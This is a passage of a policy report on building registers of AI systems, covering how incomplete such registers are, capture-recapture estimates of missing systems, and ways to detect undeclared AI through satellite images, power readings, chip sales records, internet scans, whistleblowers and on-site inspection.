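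Registers omit an unknown number of systems because of security exemptions. The US Defense Department publishes no inventory, and the Dutch finance ministry has a separate category for exempt algorithms. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out procedures for handling sensitive information. Exemptions can be justified, for example when a full description of a fraud detection system could help people evade it. But unless a government publishes the number of exempt systems, outsiders cannot tell exemptions from oversights.

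Finally, some operators probably ignore the rules, but this is the hardest cause to prove. The State Police would not tell Zou whether they had submitted anything for the inventory. They may have ignored the duty, but they may also have had an approved exemption or read the rules differently.

The audits do not show what share of the omissions each cause explains. Researchers could estimate these shares for unregistered satellites by looking up the satellites on other lists, but AI auditors rarely have a second list that good.

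### Estimating the total from two lists

If auditors have a second, independent list, they can estimate how many systems are missing from both lists, using the formula that applies to the US and Russian satellite catalogues. Biologists count fish in much the same way. They tag some fish, release them and later check what share of a second catch is tagged. If the share is 40%, they probably tagged about 40% of the fish in the lake.

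Suppose a register lists *n*₁ systems, an independent search finds *n*₂, and *m* systems are on both lists. If the search is equally likely to find registered and unregistered systems, the registered share of what it finds (*m*/*n*₂) should be close to the register's share of all *N* systems (*n*₁/*N*). Setting the two equal gives

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In a hypothetical example, a register lists 200 systems. Investigators who have not seen it find 150 systems in contracts and other records, and 60 of these are on the register. The estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500, so the register covers 40%.

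| Invented example | On the register | Not on the register | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators found it | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Investigators did not find it | 140 | 210 (estimated) | 350 (estimated) |
| Total | 200 | 300 (estimated) | 500 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 290 different systems, so about 210 are on neither. With a sample of 150, sampling error alone means the true coverage could easily be anywhere from 32% to 48%, which corresponds to a total of roughly 420 to 620 systems.

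The estimate is too low if some systems are missing from both lists. Suppose companies in the example also run 300 systems entirely inside their own data centres, without declaring them or leaving any public record. The true total is then 800, but the three numbers in the formula don't change, so the estimate is still 500. The register covers 25% of systems rather than the estimated 40%.

The same error occurs, in a milder form, when some systems are merely harder to find than others. Suppose each list includes half of 400 conspicuous systems and a tenth of 600 obscure ones, and that within each group, being on one list makes a system no more likely to be on the other. Each list then has 260 entries, and about 106 systems are on both. The formula gives a total of about 640 instead of the true 1,000. Conspicuous systems are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large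 and the lists look more complete than they are.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. The same product may have one name in a contract and another in the register. If the investigators in the first example missed 10 of the 60 matches for this reason, their estimate would rise from 500 to 600. Entries that are not AI, like those in the US federal inventories, can also inflate the estimate.

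The investigators must also search without favouring systems that are missing from the register. Zou's article concentrated on programs missing from New York's inventory, so using its examples in the formula would make the overlap artificially small and the estimated total much too large. The Dutch count has the opposite problem, because the same organisations supplied both lists and probably left any system they had forgotten off both.

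A fairer test would be to choose agencies at random and compile a list of their AI tools from contracts and staff interviews before anyone looked at the register. The list and the register would have to use the same definition of an AI system and cover the same period. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of system that such a search can find.

### Private and secret systems

Public bodies are unusually easy to audit because many of their contracts are public, auditors can ask them for information, and journalists can question officials. Companies have fewer such obligations, and much of their AI leaves no public record, so the 5% from the Dutch count can't be used to estimate how complete a register of private AI would be.

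A register of the largest AI developers could well be much more complete than that. Only a small number of companies can afford very large training runs, and most of them advertise their models, so a missing name would be easy to notice. A list of the systems those companies run internally would be much harder to check, because a company could leave one out without customers or competitors noticing.

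The public-sector audits are most useful as evidence about honest mistakes. Like a public agency, a large company can misread a definition, overlook AI in software it has bought or put off the paperwork. The audits are much less useful on deliberate concealment, because a Dutch ministry has little to gain from hiding a tool that summarises documents, while an AI company may want to keep a powerful new system secret from its rivals.

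Auditors with the right access can examine secret government systems. In September 2026 the CTIVD, the watchdog for the Dutch intelligence services, concluded that both the civilian and the military service knew too little about how they developed and used AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *CTIVD* (2026). A confidential register of their systems would therefore probably be incomplete even if both services declared everything they knew about.

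## Finding AI systems that their operators do not declare

Radar detects a satellite whether or not its owner has declared it. No single instrument does the same for AI systems, but several sources give partial evidence. Satellite images show data centres, sales records show who bought the chips, internet scans find some of the servers that run models, and employees know what their company runs. Most of these sources work much better for large installations than for small ones.

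Much of the recent research is about how rival states could check each other's compliance with treaties to limit AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes between checking that declarations are true and checking that they are complete. To check completeness, inspectors have to account for all the work that known data centres do and look for undeclared ones. A register needs the same checks but can tolerate more error than a treaty, which a single missed violation could defeat. A list that covers 90% of systems is still useful.

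### Satellite images of data centres

Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on the AI industry, identifies AI data centres by three features: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electricity substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. Its researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases, then study satellite images of it and any permits they can find. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they were studying a Meta site in Ohio and found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

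The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units, multiply by the typical capacity of each and subtract an allowance for other equipment. At one Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implies 211.7 MW.

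That match was unusually close. Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the other figures it had for comparison. It had used some of those figures to adjust its method, so the range probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. A separate analysis suggests that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. That is close to the satellite catalogue's coverage of objects larger than 10 cm, but the share of sites in the database is probably much lower, because the largest sites hold so many of the chips.

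Small data centres are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined the results of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample that used more than 10 MW, roughly the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and the result assumes that nobody was trying to hide the sites. But the difference has a physical cause. A 10 MW site usually needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. The equipment at a 1 MW site could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits inside a 12-metre container.

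If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take 29 days to complete a training run of 10^25 operations and nearly ten months to complete one of 10^26. The smallest sites that the program reliably found are therefore about the size needed for the training runs that lawmakers have wanted to register. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, and many models can run on a single server.

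Images are also useful for checking companies' claims about sites they have announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's press releases. The builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed parts of the foundations still missing. The steelwork seemed to be nearing completion only in August, although the builder may have meant something else by "steel structures". In Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at an xAI site, but xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The study concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or monitoring finished ones.

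A data centre's existence does not show what runs in it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100 chips, but labels Google DeepMind's use of it "speculative". AI companies often rent computers from other firms under secret agreements, so even a perfect map of data centres would not identify the AI systems running in them.

### Power readings

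Electricity companies can spot a large data centre by its high demand, which hardly falls at night. But other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, have similar demand. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A data centre that draws only 0.1 MW is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Inspectors can learn more from a meter inside the building. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a laboratory test using 930 five-second recordings of the power used by a single Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From these recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

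Inspectors would rarely have a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a whole data centre, and finds that a single power meter outside the operator's control can detect training in which many chips work in step. An inspector could then learn that somebody was training an AI model, but not which model or what it was for.

Power draw is a poor guide to total computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work power readings could fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 116% of the declared machine's capacity, so the readings set no useful limit. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%, which is still the output of 5,900 chips at a site with 100,000.

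### Chip sales records

Advanced AI chips are easier to count than AI systems because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. They attribute another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

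Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to tell who is using it. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. A sales record also becomes misleading if someone resells the chip or smuggles it abroad.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips reached China in breach of American export controls up to the end of 2025. The diversions alleged in court cases and press investigations add up to computing capacity equal to nearly 300,000 H100s. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median estimate of 530,000. A second method, based on the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market and how much each one sold, gave 700,000. Combining the two methods gave 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

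The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but both rely on guesses about what investigators missed. The researchers assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Trade statistics provide another check, because exporting and importing countries each keep their own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though such figures can also differ for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found further cases in six months of government records and warned that its findings almost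 certainly understate the volume.

### Internet scans and agent traffic

An internet scan is the closest thing to radar for finding small deployed models. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for running AI models on one's own computer. Every day for a year, they tried every public address in IPv4, the older internet address system, and recorded each one where Ollama answered. The replies also listed the models installed there.

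Over the year, 152,137 addresses responded, of which 16,059 were still responding on the last day. Half responded on five days or fewer, and about a quarter on only one. On an average day around 770 addresses appeared and a similar number disappeared, so nearly 6% of the population changed daily. A register that kept every address would have been almost 90% out of date by the end of the year. Some computers probably changed address during the year, which would make the servers look more numerous and shorter-lived than they were.

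It was also hard to tell who ran them. Only 43% of the addresses had a name attached in the internet's directory, and 21% had one that passed a basic check. Many of the names belonged to hosting companies, not their customers. But ten cloud providers accounted for 47% of the observations, so a regulator could reach many of the operators through those providers.

The scan missed most private use. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and the researchers did not look for other programs that do the same job. Their results cover servers that owners left open to the internet, perhaps often by mistake, and should not be used to estimate the total.

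Websites can detect some AI agents by how they behave. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared people with seven AI browsing agents as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test website. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movements identified all seven agents, while a commercial detection service from Cloudflare identified only one. The test was small and controlled, so the method may do worse on the open web.

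Recognising an agent does not identify the person using it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a similar effort to match agents to their makers using traces in network connections and browsers. If thousands of customers use the same product, such traces might reveal the product but not which customer is using it. Neither method can detect an agent that never visits an outside website.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

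An incident can expose an undeclared system, but usually only after the system has caused harm. Similarly, the fragment that hit the satellite YunHai 1-02 in 2021 probably entered the catalogue because of the collision. Incident reports also over-represent systems whose failures are public and easy to trace. Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, so there is no way to calculate what share of undeclared systems the reports reveal.

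Whistleblowers can report a system before it does any damage, and they may know what it is for. Large AI projects involve many people who could become whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini.

If each of *n* people independently has a chance *q* of reporting an undeclared project, the chance that at least one does so is

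1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 287 people know about an undeclared project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 94%. With 20 people, it is only 18%. These figures are probably too high, because employees do not decide independently and fear of reprisals could silence all of them. The number of people who know about a project may also fall as AI does more of the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous reporting channels, with strong incentives for those who use them.

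### On-site inspection

Nuclear inspection is the usual model for checking AI declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare their nuclear material and where they keep it. Inspectors then measure the material, examine the buildings and look for undeclared sites, though they have had more success with declared sites. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

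A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous checks at every declared cluster of AI chips. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data centre entrances as highly feasible within two years. Such monitoring would show whether anyone was moving chips in or out, but not what the chips were computing.

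To find that out, inspectors could test a sample of the operator's records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal it. Inspectors could later choose some records at random, ask for the model and inputs behind each, and rerun them on a computer they trust. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

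Rerunning the work is a useful check only if an honest operator's results can be reproduced. AI chips' results appear to vary slightly between runs, which could make a mismatch hard to interpret. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the results are predictable to the last digit if the inspector knows details such as the hardware, the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. The experiments covered four types of Nvidia chip.

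Little of this is in routine use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents a service that lets outsiders confirm which model produced an answer inside protected hardware, though providers could adapt existing technology within two or three years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

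Inspectorates would also struggle to recruit. Uppsala University (2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI. Inspectors would have to revise their methods constantly, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

### Satellites and AI systems compared

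A large training site has more in common with a satellite than a deployed AI system does.

| Property | Satellite | Large training site | Deployed AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | Usually, by radar or telescope | Usually, above about 10 MW | Only if it is open to the internet or deals with outsiders |
| Persistent | Often for years, sometimes for centuries | For years | From minutes to years |
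| Copyable | No | No | Yes, at very little cost |
| Attributable | Usually, through its launch | Owner usually known, user often not | Often only to a product or hosting company |
| Changeable after listing | Orbit can change, hardware rarely does | Chips and tenants can change | Model, software and permissions can all change |

Large training sites are hard to hide because they need so much power, cooling and equipment. Observers can find many of them without the owner's help, even in a rival country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page, for example, uses satellite images and company statements to estimate the power and computing capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia.

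Small deployed copies of AI systems are hard to count because they are numerous and easy to start, move and delete. A scan finds some, but its results are soon out of date. For a register, hosting companies may be a more practical source of information than the copies themselves.

Internal deployment is a different problem, because the system may be running in a known data centre. If a company moves 10,000 chips from serving customers to running agents for its own researchers, satellite images will probably show no change. A power meter might not help either, since both jobs are inference. Outsiders would need records they could check, access to the site or information from staff.

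### A simple model of the choice to declare

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate of how real operators behave. An operator declares a system if

*pF* + *b* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that someone discovers an undeclared system, *F* is the penalty if they do, *b* is the benefit of being listed and *c* is the cost of disclosure. The cost includes paperwork and any secrets that a rival could learn from the entry. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

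| Case | *p* | *F* | *b* | *c* | *pF* + *b* | Declares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large satellite | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.45 | Yes |
| Commercial AI product | 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Secret state AI system | 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 1 | No |

A satellite's owner declares it even though the penalty for not doing so is small. Radar will almost certainly detect the satellite anyway, so the owner loses little by reporting its orbit. Rivals cannot easily discover the satellite's function, however, and disclosing it could harm the owner, which would explain why states register spy satellites but describe them so vaguely.

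The company declares its product because it wants customers, and a product that customers can find is hard to keep from a regulator. Even with a much lower chance of discovery it would still register. The break-even point is

*p* = (*c* − *b*)/*F*

which is 20% in this case. But suppose the company keeps the same system for internal use, so that the chance of discovery falls to 5% and the benefit of listing to 1. The left-hand side drops to 1.25, and the company stays silent. To change its mind, the penalty would have to exceed 80, or 16 times the figure in the table.

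Existing penalties can be too low to make a company register even when discovery is certain. A company that expected to lose more than New York's fine of $365,000 a year by registering, for example because it would reveal secrets, would need another reason to comply, such as avoiding damage to its reputation.

For the secret state system, the break-even chance of discovery is 250%, which is impossible, so better detection alone would never persuade this government to declare it. Persuading the government would also take a larger benefit, a heavier penalty or a less burdensome way to disclose.

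The model leaves out honest mistakes. An operator that has forgotten a system, or does not realise that the rules cover it, makes no calculation. Such cases seem to account for far more of the known gaps in the UN satellite register than deliberate concealment does.

### The case that rivalry defeats a shared register

Rival states might never agree to a shared register, or might join and leave out whatever matters most. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because each side needs to see enough to know that the other is complying, but what it sees may also expose military secrets. An article in War on the Rocks applies this argument to AI. The problem is acute for an AI register, because an entry detailed enough to check could reveal to a rival how advanced a system is and where its owner runs it.

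The article also points out that some nuclear treaties depended on both sides accepting rough equality, but a race for AI might give the winner a lasting monopoly. A government that hopes to win has little reason to reveal its position. Recent experience with arms control is also discouraging. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has lacked a working verification system for decades.

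This argument is convincing for secret military systems but less so for commercial products, which companies advertise to everyone, including their rivals. A register also requires less of its members than an arms treaty does, because they have to list their systems but not give them up.

### Confidential entries, inspection and shared benefits

Confidential entries would let a state declare a system while revealing less about it. The state could tell an inspectorate that the system exists and deposit a fingerprint of its full description, to be checked only if there were an incident or a dispute. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods by which one side runs an agreed calculation on its private data and proves to the other that the result is correct, without showing the data. A state might use these methods to prove that a listed model had passed a safety test, but it could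 not use them to prove that the list was complete.

Inspection would make undeclared systems easier to find, but it creates a risk of spying. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by accepting an escort from the host country. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could examine the design of any monitoring device and limit what it transmits.

States and companies would also be more willing to join the register if they got something in return, as satellite operators get collision warnings. Registered operators could receive early notice of a dangerous flaw in a model they run. States might benefit through trade. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how buyers used its chips, it could replace some of its broad export bans with narrower rules. Buyers would get the chips, and American firms would earn more.

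In the illustrative model, none of these measures is enough by itself to make the secret state system worth declaring. Suppose confidentiality reduces what the government loses by declaring from 50 to 10, shared benefits are worth 5, and inspection raises the chance of discovery from 5% to 30%. With confidentiality alone, the government gains 1 by declaring and loses 10. With only the other two measures, it gains 11 and loses 50. With all three, it gains 11 and loses 10, so declaring is barely worthwhile. If the secret were slightly more valuable, the government would not declare the system.

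### Registration as a condition of access

Governments could instead require registration from anyone who wants to buy chips, use cloud services or sell to customers. Chips are the most promising of these because they have so few suppliers. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a register of chip locations. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that exporters notify the US government whenever a controlled chip changes hands, and that chips carry software that lets owners prove the chips are not in China.

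Cloud companies could check who their customers are and refuse those without a registration. Only two of the eight proposals include such checks, although much computing is rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing capacity equal to about 2.8 million H100s (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), much of it through the cloud.

Governments can regulate commercial AI products by controlling access to markets, since a company cannot sell a product without showing it to customers. This does not work for systems that a company only uses itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore suggests that every AI system should need approval before deployment, including internal deployment. A regulator would still need records, inspectors or informants to find out whether a company was running a system it had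 not submitted for approval.

These conditions work best on operators with no good alternative supplier. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, so access to American chips is still valuable to Chinese companies. But the smuggling estimates suggest that many of them have obtained chips without permission. Access rules have even less effect on a government that runs its own models on its own chips, or on people who have already downloaded model weights.
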